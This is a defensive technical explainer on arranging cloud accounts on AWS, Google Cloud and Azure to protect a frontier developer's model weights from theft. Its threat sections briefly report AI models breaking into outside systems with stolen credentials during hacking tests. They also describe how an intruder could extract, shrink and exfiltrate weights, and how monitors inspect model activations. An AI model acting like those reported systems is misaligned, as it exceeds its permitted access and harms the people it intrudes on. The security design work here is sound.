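# Cloud account and project layouts for isolating AI model weights

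## Model weights, cloud accounts and the attackers in question

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and they determine nearly everything the model can do. Companies that train large models often rent computers from a public cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The weights are then in the provider's storage, and a system of permissions controls who can read them.

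Cloud permissions are organized around the account, the basic container for a customer's resources and the rules about who may use them. AWS calls this container an account, Google Cloud calls it a project, and Azure calls it a subscription. A developer can run everything in one account, or use separate accounts for the weights, training jobs, evaluations, public-facing service, encryption keys and logs, so that one stolen login does not open all of them. Each provider publishes ready-made account layouts for this purpose, known as landing zones.

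A hypothetical developer might have 200 researchers, ten cloud accounts and one model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns).

### How large weights and checkpoints are

At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, the developer's model takes up 2 terabytes (TB). Developers often round each parameter to 4 bits to make a model cheaper to run, which would shrink this one to 0.5 TB. Real 4-bit files are somewhat bigger. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, gives 594 gigabytes for a 4-bit model of a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. One likely reason is that some components keep a higher precision and the file also contains the data needed to interpret the rounded numbers, as *Paging the Experts* (2026) reports for a different model's "4-bit" file.

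A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. Developers save them often because large training runs keep breaking. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, cite a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. To resume exactly where it stopped, a run needs more than the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), works from a 32-bit master copy of every parameter and keeps two running averages for each, called moments. Per parameter, that makes:

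2 bytes (16-bit weight) + 4 (32-bit master copy) + 4 (first moment) + 4 (second moment) = 14 bytes

For 1 trillion parameters, the total is 14 TB, close to the 13.8 TB that *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports for a trillion-parameter checkpoint. The total depends on the software. The format in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) leaves out the separate 16-bit copy and needs about 12 bytes a parameter, or about 12 TB here.

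| What is in the file | Bytes per parameter | Size at 1 trillion parameters | Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | about 7 minutes |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB | about 27 minutes |
| Full training checkpoint with Adam state | 14 | 14 TB | about 3 hours |

A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer state, so the size of the weights matters more than the size of the full checkpoint. An intruder who can run programs inside the cloud could extract the 2 TB of weights from a 14 TB checkpoint, round them to 4 bits and send out 0.5 TB, with some loss of quality. The research organization RAND (2024) assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. That is reasonable, but a thief may need to move much less data than a full checkpoint. Every checkpoint also contains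 a usable model, and RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes finding an extra, less well protected copy.

### Why theft cannot be undone

RAND argues for guarding weights ahead of other assets because a frontier model costs far more to build than to run. Building one takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing power. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run them. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), and a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

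A developer can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot revoke stolen weights. While a model runs only on the developer's systems, the developer can see misuse and act on it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned accounts that had misused its Claude models. The same article quotes the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos on models whose weights anyone can download, where users can bypass the safeguards. Someone who steals weights can do the same. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, but people can still use it to do harm in the meantime.

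### One request to read a weights file

In cloud systems, a principal is a person, service or machine that can receive permissions. A policy is a written rule that allows or denies particular actions. A role is a set of permissions that an approved principal can take on for a limited time.

Suppose that one of the 200 researchers works in the developer's evaluation account on AWS and wants to read a file that sits in the weights account. AWS's *How IAM works* sets out the general sequence (IAM, for Identity and Access Management, is the service that makes these decisions):

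1. The researcher signs in through the company's identity provider, the sign-in system whose word the cloud accounts accept about who a user is.
2. The researcher takes on a role in the evaluation account. Call it "eval-reader". AWS issues temporary credentials for it, and the researcher's software uses them to sign every request from then on.
3. The software asks the storage service for the file. The request names the action (read), the resource (this file) and the principal (eval-reader, in this researcher's session), and carries details such as the network address and the time.
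4. AWS looks at the policies in the evaluation account. The starting answer is no, so some policy there must allow eval-reader to read the file.
5. AWS looks at the policies in the weights account, above all the one on the bucket, the storage container that holds the file. It too must allow eval-reader to read.
6. If both accounts allow the request, the file comes back. If either does not, the researcher gets an "Access Denied" error.

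An explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every permission. The organization can also set guardrail policies above the accounts, which limit what policies inside each account can grant.

AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* describes a similar case. Carlos, a developer with a role in one account, tries to save a file to a bucket of production logs in another. AWS refuses because a policy in his own account denies him access to any bucket with "log" in its name. He then tries the production bucket he had meant to use, and the save succeeds because both his own account and the bucket's policy allow it.

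A training job follows much the same path, except that it starts with software instead of a person, so the software needs its own identity. Google calls this a service account and Azure calls it a "managed identity". On AWS, a program usually takes on a role, as a person does.

Not every cloud uses AWS's double check. Google Cloud decides access using the allow policy attached to the resource and the policies the resource inherits from its project and the levels above it. A customer can also limit the caller's side by adding a principal access boundary policy. Azure uses role assignments, each of which gives a principal a set of permissions over a given scope. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, Azure gathers the assignments that apply to the resource, refuses the request if a deny assignment applies, and otherwise checks whether the caller's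 roles cover the action. Assignments add up, so a narrow role does not reduce the permissions granted by a broad one. Both Google and Microsoft use "role" to mean the set of permissions itself, which does not imply a time limit.

### Why an account boundary is harder to cross by mistake than a folder

It would be simpler for the developer to keep everything in one account, with the weights in one folder and the evaluation data in another, but standard AWS storage buckets have a flat structure. AWS's *Organizing objects in the Amazon S3 console by using folders* explains that the console shows a folder wherever several file names begin with the same string of characters. A rule that keeps evaluation staff out of the weights folder therefore depends on how file names begin, and it works only as long as everyone writes it correctly in every relevant policy.

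A permissions mistake is more dangerous within a single account than across accounts. For most resources, a caller from the same account needs an allow from only one side, either the policy on the caller or the policy on the resource (AWS, 2025). Policies on encryption keys and on who may take on a role are stricter. Suppose an engineer means to let the eval-reader role read one bucket but gives it permission to read "all buckets". If everything is in one account and no other policy denies access, every researcher who can take on that role can read the weights. Keeping the weights in their own account prevents this, because a policy in that account would also have to allow the access.

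*Organizing Your AWS Environment Using Multiple Accounts* (AWS, 2025) says that no access is allowed between accounts unless the customer explicitly allows it. AWS is describing its own product, but a customer can test the claim with a single request. AWS also has its own reasons to keep that boundary secure, since accounts also isolate customers from one another within the same cloud, according to AWS's *Account Structure*.

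Some mistakes still cross the account boundary. If the weights account's policy names another account instead of a single role, the administrators of that other account decide who gets in. If somebody makes a bucket public, the caller needs no account at all. On Google Cloud, an error in the evaluation project does not by itself expose the weights project, but one careless grant on the weights project does. So does a careless grant on a folder (Google's term for a group of projects) or on the whole organization, because it applies to everything beneath it. Azure's scopes nest in the same way. On all three clouds, the boundary protects well against errors made in the other accounts, but much less against errors made in the weights account or above it.

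### A compromised researcher and a compromised service

How well a layout protects model weights depends on who already has access to the accounts. Account separation is mainly meant to handle two cases.

The first attacker is a compromised researcher. This may be an insider who decides to steal or gives in to a bribe or a threat, or an outsider who has taken over an honest researcher's session. The two cases call for very different investigations, but their requests look the same in the cloud. Both arrive with valid credentials for eval-reader, so the policies allow or deny them as usual. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials. They broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed a good deal about how feasible some other attacks were.

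A compromised service is a training job, a build pipeline (the software that assembles and releases other software) or an AI agent whose credentials are misused. A program cannot answer a prompt on a phone, so the usual second sign-in step does not protect these accounts. Many services run around the clock and training jobs routinely write terabytes, so a large transfer is less conspicuous than it would be from a researcher's laptop. An AI agent can also be the thief, with no outsider involved. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models, during a test of their hacking ability, had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

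In both cases, the blast radius should be measured, which is everything the attacker can reach from that one principal, directly or in several steps. If the hypothetical developer kept everything in one account, a researcher whose role had gained too many permissions might reach the weights, the encryption keys and the logs that would have recorded the theft. If the developer used ten accounts, the same role could reach only its own account and whatever the other accounts permit it to access.

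### Attacks that permissions do not govern

Account separation controls permissions, so it does not stop attacks that bypass permission checks. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. A good layout helps directly against several of them, such as exposed credentials, misconfigured policies and stray copies, and it limits what a bribed employee can reach.

A careful account layout does not protect model weights from someone who gets physical access to the servers. It also doesn't help if the flaw is in the provider's own systems, such as the code that evaluates policies or the software that separates customers on shared machines, because every account boundary depends on that code working properly. Nor does it stop an attacker from copying a model through its outputs. In distillation, an attacker asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers, and each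 question can be a request that the attacker is entitled to make as a paying customer. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. Because of these limits, RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop, require much more than a careful account layout.

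## How AWS, Google Cloud and Azure arrange accounts

In all three providers' landing zones, the top level is the organization, which holds every account the customer has with that provider. On Azure, the organization is a tenant (the customer's directory of users) together with a tree of groups. Below the organization, accounts sit in groups that AWS calls organizational units, Google Cloud calls folders and Azure calls management groups. Permissions spread differently in each design, however, so the same mistake can expose a weights file on one cloud and not on another.

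### The AWS Security Reference Architecture

AWS published its Security Reference Architecture in 2021 and restructured it in December 2025, according to its revision history. AWS (2025) says in its introduction that the design draws on experience with enterprise customers. AWS's *Dedicated accounts structure* lists the architecture's six types of account.

The customer uses the management account to create the organization and govern the other accounts. A Security group holds the security-tooling and log-archive accounts. The security team runs monitoring and response for the whole organization from the first, and the second collects logs from every account. An Infrastructure group holds a network account, which serves as the gateway between the customer's applications and the internet, and a shared-services account for things many teams use, such as the staff directory. The customer's software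 runs in application accounts, which belong to a Workloads group. The hypothetical developer's weights, training, evaluation and inference accounts would all go in the Workloads group.

AWS recommends organizing application accounts by software service instead of by team, so that reorganizations do not disrupt them. For example, an evaluation account set up this way keeps its permissions when two research teams merge.

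The reference design covers a single region, a geographic cluster of data centers. Most AWS services run separately in each region, so a developer that trains in three regions has to set up the security services in all three. AWS tells customers to disable regions they don't use. Otherwise an intruder could start machines or copy files in a region that nobody monitors.

### Google Cloud's enterprise foundations blueprint

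Google Cloud's enterprise foundations blueprint sorts workloads by environment, with one folder for production, one for development and one called "nonproduction", which holds a copy of the production environment for testing. Other folders hold networking, shared resources and the tools that build everything else.

The shared folder has separate projects for audit logs, security alerts, encryption keys and secrets (passwords and other credentials that software uses). Each environment also has its own projects for keys and for secrets. Google's design separates keys from the start, whereas none of AWS's six account types exists mainly to hold keys.

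The "bootstrap" folder contains a service account and the pipeline that uses it to create the organization's foundations. This account needs very broad permissions because it creates other projects and sets their policies. An attacker who controlled it might not need to compromise a researcher to get the weights.

### The Azure landing zone

Microsoft's *What is an Azure landing zone?* divides the design into a platform landing zone, which central teams run, and application landing zones, each of which hosts one workload. The platform landing zone has management groups for security, management, connectivity and identity, each with a dedicated subscription. Workloads go into other management groups, called "Corp" (for workloads that need the corporate network), "Online" (for those that may need direct internet connections) and "Local" (for those on Azure Local clusters). Another group holds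 sandboxes, where staff can experiment under looser policies.

Microsoft used to recommend running Sentinel, its security monitoring product, on the same central log store that operations staff used. *A New Platform Management Group & Subscription for Security* (jtracey93msft, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, explains that customer feedback showed many organizations already kept Sentinel in a separate subscription. Microsoft added the security group and its subscription to the design in July 2025 to match. The new subscription starts out empty, so creating it does not add any monitoring by itself.

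Unlike Google, Microsoft advises against separate account groups for production, testing and development. It recommends separate subscriptions within the same group.

### The AI versions of 2025 and 2026

AWS and Microsoft have adapted their designs for AI, mainly for companies that build applications on top of models. AWS's AI guide (2026) focuses on the layer that gives applications access to models and tools. It does not cover the infrastructure layer, where a frontier developer does most of its training.

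The layout in AWS's *Integrating a traditional cloud workload with Amazon Bedrock* has two main accounts, one of which holds an ordinary business application. The other, the Generative AI account, uses Bedrock, AWS's managed service for running models. Depending on the customer's needs, it hosts inference, model customization, document search and autonomous agents. In an earlier edition, AWS also gave generative AI applications their own organizational unit.

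This layout makes sense for a bank that adds a chatbot to its website, because it limits who can reach the sensitive data on the AI side. A frontier developer that copied it would put its public service, agents and customized models in one account, where an error in an agent's role could expose the weights directly.

Microsoft generally advises that customers don't need a separate landing zone for AI, since "AI is just another workload or service". It also offers a ready-made one for AI applications and agents, *AI Landing Zones*, which it still labels a preview. AI on Azure's infrastructure is left to a future version. Mohapatra (2025), on Microsoft's community site, describes a pattern with separate subscriptions for connectivity, AI applications, an AI hub and AI services. A second post, *Securing AI Workloads with Microsoft Defender for Cloud, Purview and Sentinel* (Mohapatra, 2025),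 lists valuable model intellectual property among the things that need strong protection. But judging by their names, none of the four subscriptions is only for storing weights.

### One mistaken grant on three clouds

Suppose the developer wants all 200 researchers to be able to read files in the evaluation account, and the engineer who sets this up makes the permission too broad.

On AWS, the engineer lets the eval-reader role read "all buckets" instead of one. Researchers can now read every bucket in the evaluation account, unless a policy denies it. The new permission alone doesn't let them read buckets in the other nine accounts, because AWS also requires the account that owns a bucket to allow access. According to AWS, the owner can allow a whole account, a role or a single session of a role. If the weights bucket's policy already allowed the whole evaluation account, perhaps for one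 automated test, the engineer's mistake would let all 200 researchers read the weights.

On Google Cloud, the engineer gives the researchers a role for reading stored files but grants it on the production folder instead of the evaluation project. Every project in the folder inherits the grant. If the developer followed the blueprint and kept its evaluation and weights projects in that folder, all 200 researchers could immediately read the weights, even though nobody had changed the weights project.

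The administrators of the weights project can't fix this by giving the researchers a narrower role there. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* explains that a resource's permissions are the union of those set on it and those it inherits. In its example, a user named Kalani has the Editor role on a project. Giving Kalani the weaker Viewer role on one resource in that project changes nothing, because Kalani still inherits the Editor role from the project. A deny policy would block the researchers if someone created one.

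Google advises customers to grant roles at the smallest scope needed, and to use the folder level when a group needs a role across multiple projects. An engineer who follows the second recommendation to give researchers access to the evaluation and training projects could accidentally include the weights project if it is in the same folder. Google also notes that moving a resource into a folder could give a user additional roles on it. If the weights project moved into a folder where researchers already had read access, they would gain access to the weights without anyone granting it.

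On Azure, the engineer assigns a storage-reading role on the Corp management group. Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* lists four levels for assigning a role: the management group, the subscription, the resource group (a collection of resources within a subscription) and the single resource. Lower levels inherit roles assigned at higher ones, so every subscription under Corp receives the permission, including the weights subscription if the developer put it there. Microsoft explains that these subscriptions also use one directory to identify users, so the researchers can access the weights subscription without a new sign-in arrangement.

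Microsoft presents this inheritance as a convenience, since one assignment can replace many separate ones. But in its landing zone guidance, it advises customers not to give application teams roles on management groups, because of the risk from inheritance. Platform teams may have such roles, but only through a system that activates them when needed. A developer that followed this advice would avoid the engineer's mistake, though the platform team could still reach the weights.

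An AWS administrator can make a comparable error by using the company's central sign-in service to give researchers a reading role in all ten accounts at once, but only by selecting the weights account along with the others. A grant on a Google folder or an Azure management group includes the weights account automatically, so AWS's default is safer against this kind of mistake. On Google Cloud and Azure, much depends on which folder or management group holds the weights account and who can grant permissions at that level.

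### Guardrail policies

A guardrail policy sits above an account and limits what people inside it can do, or who can reach its resources, but never grants access. On AWS, service control policies apply to principals, and resource control policies apply to resources. The developer could attach a resource control policy to the weights account that denies every request to read a stored file if the caller's organization ID is not the developer's own, with an exception for AWS's own services where they need one. If an engineer then made the weights bucket public by mistake, a stranger's request would still fail. The policy would not stop a thief with stolen eval-reader credentials, because that role belongs to the developer's organization even when the thief uses it from another country. Google's organization policies and Azure Policy mostly govern how customers configure resources, for example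 by forbidding public storage. Bertram (2026) explains in *Build Azure Landing Zones That Prevent Cloud Sprawl* that Azure role assignments control who can act, while policies control whether the result complies. According to Google Cloud, an organization policy set on a project replaces the one from above by default unless it is set to inherit, so a carelessly written project policy can remove a guardrail.

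### Why logs get their own account

An intruder with full control of an account can delete the logs stored there. The developer would then know the account had been compromised but might never learn whether the intruder had taken the weights. All three designs therefore collect logs centrally, outside the accounts that researchers and services use.

AWS describes its log archive in the most detail. The log-archive chapter of its *Security OU* calls for storing logs where nobody can alter them and only controlled, automated processes can reach them. Options include a lock that stops anyone from deleting or overwriting a file and an integrity check that shows whether a log was changed or deleted after delivery. AWS also recommends encrypting the logs with a customer-managed key, so that a reader needs permission to use the key as well as to read the file.

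AWS's *Security OU and accounts* recommends keeping all other software out of the log-archive account, including programs that analyze the logs. Those programs run elsewhere and read the logs through limited roles, so fewer people and services need access to the account. It also recommends a guardrail policy that prevents anyone from changing or deleting the central log files.

In this design, the security team manages organization-wide logging from the security-tooling account, but the logs are stored in the separate log-archive account. Users in other accounts can see that the logging exists but cannot change it, so an intruder who became administrator of the weights account could not switch it off.

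CloudTrail, the AWS service that makes these records, doesn't log "data events" by default, because there are often so many of them. Reading a file from a bucket is a data event, so the default log would show that somebody took on the eval-reader role but not that the same session then read 2 TB of weights. AWS advises customers to turn on data events for critical resources, and a developer should do so for every bucket that holds a checkpoint.

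### Security tools that can reach every account

The security team needs to see the whole organization, and the people it monitors should not be able to turn off its tools. A separate security-tooling account meets both needs. It also gives attackers a new target, because some roles in it can act in every other account.

Each AWS account has a root user, the account's original login. AWS denies requests by default, but it exempts the root user and gives it full access to the account. A customer with ten accounts would normally have ten root logins to protect. The customer can instead remove the root credentials from its member accounts (all except the management account) and carry out a few root tasks from the security-tooling account.

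This is a real improvement, since it removes credentials that somebody could steal. But according to the security-tooling chapter of AWS's *Security OU*, a principal with the right permission can then delete the policy on a storage bucket in a member account, or re-enable the account's root credentials. An attacker who took over that principal could proceed as follows:

1. The attacker deletes the policy on the weights bucket. Roles in other accounts lose their access, because they depended on that policy for an allow. But any denials in the policy disappear too, so a role inside the weights account with a broad reading permission might now be able to read files that the policy had protected.
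2. The attacker re-enables the root login of the weights account. If the attacker also controls the email address registered for that account, a password reset gives full access, limited only by the guardrail policies above the account.

No researcher's role could do either of these things. The risk exists only in AWS organizations where the customer has turned on central root access and explicitly granted the permission. AWS recommends that roles that can make changes be few, tightly controlled and monitored.

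Ordinary investigations need much less access. AWS's guidance distinguishes view-only access, which shows how a customer has configured an account, from read-only access, which can include the data. Read-only access to model weights may be enough to steal them. The security-tooling chapter describes read-only or audit roles as typical in the security-tooling account, while *Security OU and accounts* recommends view-only access for investigations. View-only access is the better choice for the weights account because it lets a security analyst check who has permission to read a bucket without being able to download its contents.

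Automated response tools raise the same difficulty. They normally run in the security-tooling account, and some need permission to change things in other accounts, such as to disable a compromised role within seconds. A developer could give each tool only the permissions it needs and deny most of them access to the weights account, but the response would then be slower if an attack reached the weights.

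### What the designs assume

The providers expect customers to adapt these designs, and AWS says customers will need to modify its recommendations. Some of the designs' assumptions fit a frontier AI developer badly.

An ordinary company has many fairly small workloads and can give each its own account. Microsoft allows several subscriptions per workload, but mainly to get around scaling and service limits. A frontier training run is a single workload spread over thousands of processors that constantly exchange parts of the model's state, so the developer can't practically divide it into small accounts for security. An intruder who controls the training account is therefore already close to the whole model, however well the other nine accounts are separated.

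The designs also suit teams that work independently. Google recommends an organization with folders and projects for larger companies where "each team is responsible for their own set of applications and services". Such teams need little from one another, so the company can leave most accounts without access to the others. At the hypothetical developer, most of the 200 researchers work on the same model. Training produces checkpoints that evaluation has to test and inference has to load. The developer must therefore give several accounts access to its most valuable files.

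The last assumption is that no single file is worth as much as the company. If a retailer loses control of one of its fifty applications but keeps the rest, its account layout has worked. The developer's layout is meant to protect the weights, so keeping the other nine accounts doesn't make up for losing the one that holds them.

Ordinary advice about spare copies can put model weights at risk. AWS's design archives backups with logs, and Google's includes a second copy of the production environment for testing. Spare copies protect a company against losing a customer database, but a developer that applied these designs to weights unchanged might put a copy in a test project that far more people can access.

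### The three designs compared

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Account | Project | Subscription |
| Account group | Organizational unit | Folder | Management group |
| How the design sorts workloads | By software service | By environment, then by workload | By policy and network needs, then by workload and environment |
| Where central logs go | Log-archive account | Logging project in the "common" folder | Management subscription, with security logs in the security subscription |
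| Where security tools run | Security-tooling account | Security project in the "common" folder | Security subscription |
| Separate account for keys | Not among the six types | Yes, for shared services and for each environment | Not in the standard group hierarchy |
| Reach of the mistaken reading grant | The evaluation account, plus any bucket elsewhere whose policy already allows the role | Every project in the folder | Every subscription in the management group |
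| Can a narrower grant on the weights account undo it? | Not needed unless the weights bucket's policy allows the role | No, because grants add up | No, because grants add up |
| Guardrail policies | Service control policies and resource control policies | Organization policies, which a project's own policy replaces by default | Azure Policy, which governs configuration more than identity |

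## An account layout for a frontier AI developer

The providers' designs don't specify which account should hold a frontier developer's weights or which other accounts may reach that account. No frontier developer appears to have published a full map of its own accounts, so this section uses an invented layout. It takes the log-archive and security-tooling accounts from AWS's design and the separate key account from Google Cloud's. Several of its controls come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of parts of their infrastructure.

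### The ten accounts

| Account | What it holds | Who administers it | What it must never hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Master copies of finished models and of checkpoints worth keeping | A custody team of four, none of them researchers | Running programs, encryption keys |
| Keys | The keys that encrypt the weights | A different team of three | Weights |
| Training | Training jobs, training data, the current run's checkpoints | Training infrastructure team | Public-facing services, customer data |
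| Research sandbox | Researchers' own experiments, on small models | Research computing team | Any copy of the trillion-parameter model |
| Evaluation | Test questions, results, a temporary copy of the model under test | Evaluation engineers | Optimizer state, models whose tests have ended |
| Inference | The public service and the released model | Product operations team | Unreleased models, training data |
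| Untrusted code | Short-lived machines that run code written by models or strangers | Isolation specialists on the security team | Weights, passwords or other credentials |
| Build and deployment | Source code, and the pipelines that install software in other accounts | Release engineers | Weights, permanent credentials for other accounts |
| Log archive | Copies of every account's logs | Two auditors, who cannot alter the logs | Any other software |
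| Security tooling | Monitoring and response tools | Security operations team | Weights, or a role that can read them |

On AWS, the management account is in addition to these ten and should be used only for managing the organization. On Google Cloud and Azure, the weights and key accounts should be in a separate folder or management group from the researchers' accounts, because accounts inherit permissions granted on the folder or group that contains them.

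The weights account only stores files. Rounding the model to 4 bits takes computing power, so the training account has to do it and send over the 0.5 TB result as a separate file.

The current run's checkpoints stay in the training account. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped between eight and nine times a day. If the hypothetical developer's run stopped that often and had to copy a 14 TB checkpoint back from the weights account each time, the copying would take more than 24 hours for each day of training at 10 gigabits a second. Much faster links exist, but a full copy of the model would still leave the weights account several times a day, and a stolen copy would not stand out. The training account therefore always contains usable copies of the model during the run, and needs protection as strict as the weights account's until the run ends. The weights account mainly protects models that have finished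 training.

The 200 researchers install packages from the internet and run unreviewed code in the research sandbox, so the developer keeps the big model out of it. A researcher who wants to try an idea on that model submits the code for review, and the training account runs it. This is slower, so researchers will ask for exceptions. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) accepts that researchers need enough access to be productive, and that exceptions, with other controls to make up for them, are sometimes vital. But each exception opens another path to the weights, so the developer should make the review quick enough that people don't try to avoid it.

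### Who may read, write or query the weights

To query a model is to send it input and get its output back, without any access to the file.

| Account | Read weights files | Write weights files | Query a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Staff only, with a second person's approval and a time limit | Staff only, on the same terms | No |
| Keys | No | No | No |
| Training | The checkpoint a run starts from | Can add new files, but not change or delete old ones | Yes |
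| Research sandbox | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation | The checkpoint under test | No | Yes |
| Inference | Released models | No | Yes, on behalf of customers |
| Untrusted code | No | No | Only through a relay, where a test needs it |
| Build and deployment | No | No | No |
| Log archive | No | No | No |
| Security tooling | No | No | Yes, for models that review alerts |

In each of the training, evaluation and inference accounts, only one software role can read the weights. In the evaluation account, this role could be called "eval-loader", and only the machines that run the model can assume it. Researchers use a separate role, "eval-reader", which can see test results and send queries, but the weights bucket's policy gives it no access.

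People occasionally need direct access to the weight files, for example to investigate a damaged one. OpenAI's 2024 post says that access to storage holding model weights requires approval from several people and expires after a set time. Anthropic applies its ASL-3 safeguards to models that could significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its report on those safeguards describes a similar system, in which an employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets a second person's authorization at the time of the request.

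The list of people who may request access to the weights should be short. The same report defines a "sophisticated insider" as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access, and ASL-3 does not aim to stop such insiders. If all 200 researchers could request access, a standard like this would not protect against any of them. In the hypothetical layout, only the four members of the custody team can request it.

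A "No" in the table applies only to direct requests. The build and deployment account cannot read the weights, but its pipelines install software on machines that can. An attacker who added malicious code to the inference program could wait for the pipeline to install it, and the program would then read the weights with its own valid permission. To defend against this, according to its 2024 post, OpenAI restricted who could create or start infrastructure pipelines and required several people to approve code before it reached the deployment branch. The hypothetical developer needs both defenses and should treat the build account as one whose compromise could expose the weights.

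### Where reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning (RL) combines training and inference. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and software scores the attempt. The training job then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely, and the updated model makes the next attempts.

The hypothetical developer keeps the machines that generate attempts in the training account, where the weights are adjusted. The inference account serves customers and takes no part in training. If it generated the attempts, the new weights would have to cross the boundary between the accounts after every update. If the run updated the model every ten minutes, 2 TB would cross 144 times a day, or 288 TB a day. Nobody could approve each transfer by hand, and the theft of a single copy would be hard to notice in that traffic.

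RL tasks run in the untrusted-code account, separate from the weights. In a programming task, for example, the model writes code and the developer runs it to see whether it works. If that code ran in the account that holds the weights, a model that found a flaw in the surrounding software could reach them. The untrusted-code account returns only the code's output and a score.

OpenAI tightened this boundary after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces stronger isolation for workloads that execute model-generated or otherwise untrusted code, and for software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes. A scoring program that opens a file written by the model seems to belong to the second group, so the ten-account layout puts it in the untrusted-code account too.

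Some output has to return to the training account, because a model fixing a bug needs the error messages. The program that receives this output should accept plain text up to a fixed length and do little else.

OpenAI also says it designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself allow unauthorized access to the internet or other internal networks. Separate accounts alone do not achieve this, because machines in different accounts can sometimes connect over a shared network without going through the permission system. The developer has to block those connections as well.

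### Interpretability and evaluation

Interpretability research studies how a model works internally, often through its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. An ordinary query returns only the model's answer, so this research needs a running copy of the weights. Interpretability has also become part of routine testing. The October 19, 2026 version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says that all of the company's recent system cards, the reports it publishes on its models, include evidence from interpretability.

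The simplest arrangement would be to give interpretability researchers the weights in the research sandbox. The hypothetical developer has them submit code instead, and machines in the evaluation account run it beside the model. The difficulty is that the results can be larger than the model. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each of which produces 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes for every token:

100 × 16,000 × 2 bytes = 3.2 megabytes per token

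A study of 1 million tokens would produce 3.2 TB of activations, compared with 2 TB of weights. Any limit on outgoing data low enough to stop theft of the weights would also stop these files. The raw activations therefore stay in the evaluation account, and only charts and summary figures leave it. This rule hinders exploratory work most, because researchers often don't know in advance which summary they want. They can do some of this work on small models in the research sandbox, but a small model may lack the behavior they want to study.

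Some monitoring needs the same access. OpenAI's August 2026 post describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces, during RL training and evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. These detectors have to run where the model runs, so the first stage of detection happens in the training and evaluation accounts. The alerts can then go to the security-tooling account for investigation. OpenAI estimates that its whole monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors.

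Many evaluations need far less. To test how well the model answers chemistry questions, for example, a researcher only has to send it the questions and score the answers. The evaluation account's servers load the model, and researchers reach it through an internal gateway that records every query.

Query access does not expose the weights, but it still needs controls because internal queries may bypass the public service's filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap in filtering, from May 2025 until April 2026. A stolen login that can only query an unfiltered model might therefore still let someone do serious harm.

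Tests of hacking ability are the hardest to place in the layout. Evaluators often switch off the model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and the model then uses real attack tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three tests in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a mistake in an outside evaluator's setup had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

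It now asks outside evaluators to run such tests in a hardened environment that has no internet access by default, and to check the configuration before every evaluation. The environment should connect only to the model's API, the interface software uses to send it queries. The API keys that authorize queries should stay outside the environment. Before the evaluation, evaluators should also have the model try to break out of the environment under close human supervision.

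In the ten-account layout, the attack tools run in the untrusted-code account. A relay in the evaluation account adds the API key to each query, so the model under test never holds a credential it could use elsewhere. The account boundary also depends on configuration, so Anthropic's experience applies to it too, and the developer should test it along with everything else before each evaluation.

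### The public service

The inference account has the most outside contact because it receives customers' requests from all over the world. The machines that answer those requests need the weights in usable form. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI argued in 2024 that models must be accessible online to be useful, and that this exposes them to attack.

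The developer can at least limit what a thief would find in the account. It holds the released model, in its 4-bit version if that is what customers use, but no optimizer state or copy of the next model. Within the account, gateway servers take requests from the internet and pass them to the model servers, which hold the weights and accept connections only from the gateway.

Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes another defense, which is to limit how fast data can leave the environments where weights are stored. Anthropic called its controls preliminary, but expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before being noticed, even after compromising much else.

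Such limits work less well for a busy public service. Suppose the hypothetical developer's service sends customers 1 million tokens a second at about 4 bytes each, or 4 megabytes a second. The limit must be somewhat higher to allow for busy periods. A thief who could use another 4 megabytes a second would need about 35 hours to take the 0.5 TB version. The evaluation account sends out much less, so the developer can set a far lower limit there. At 0.1 megabytes a second, the same theft would take about 58 days.

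### What developers have published

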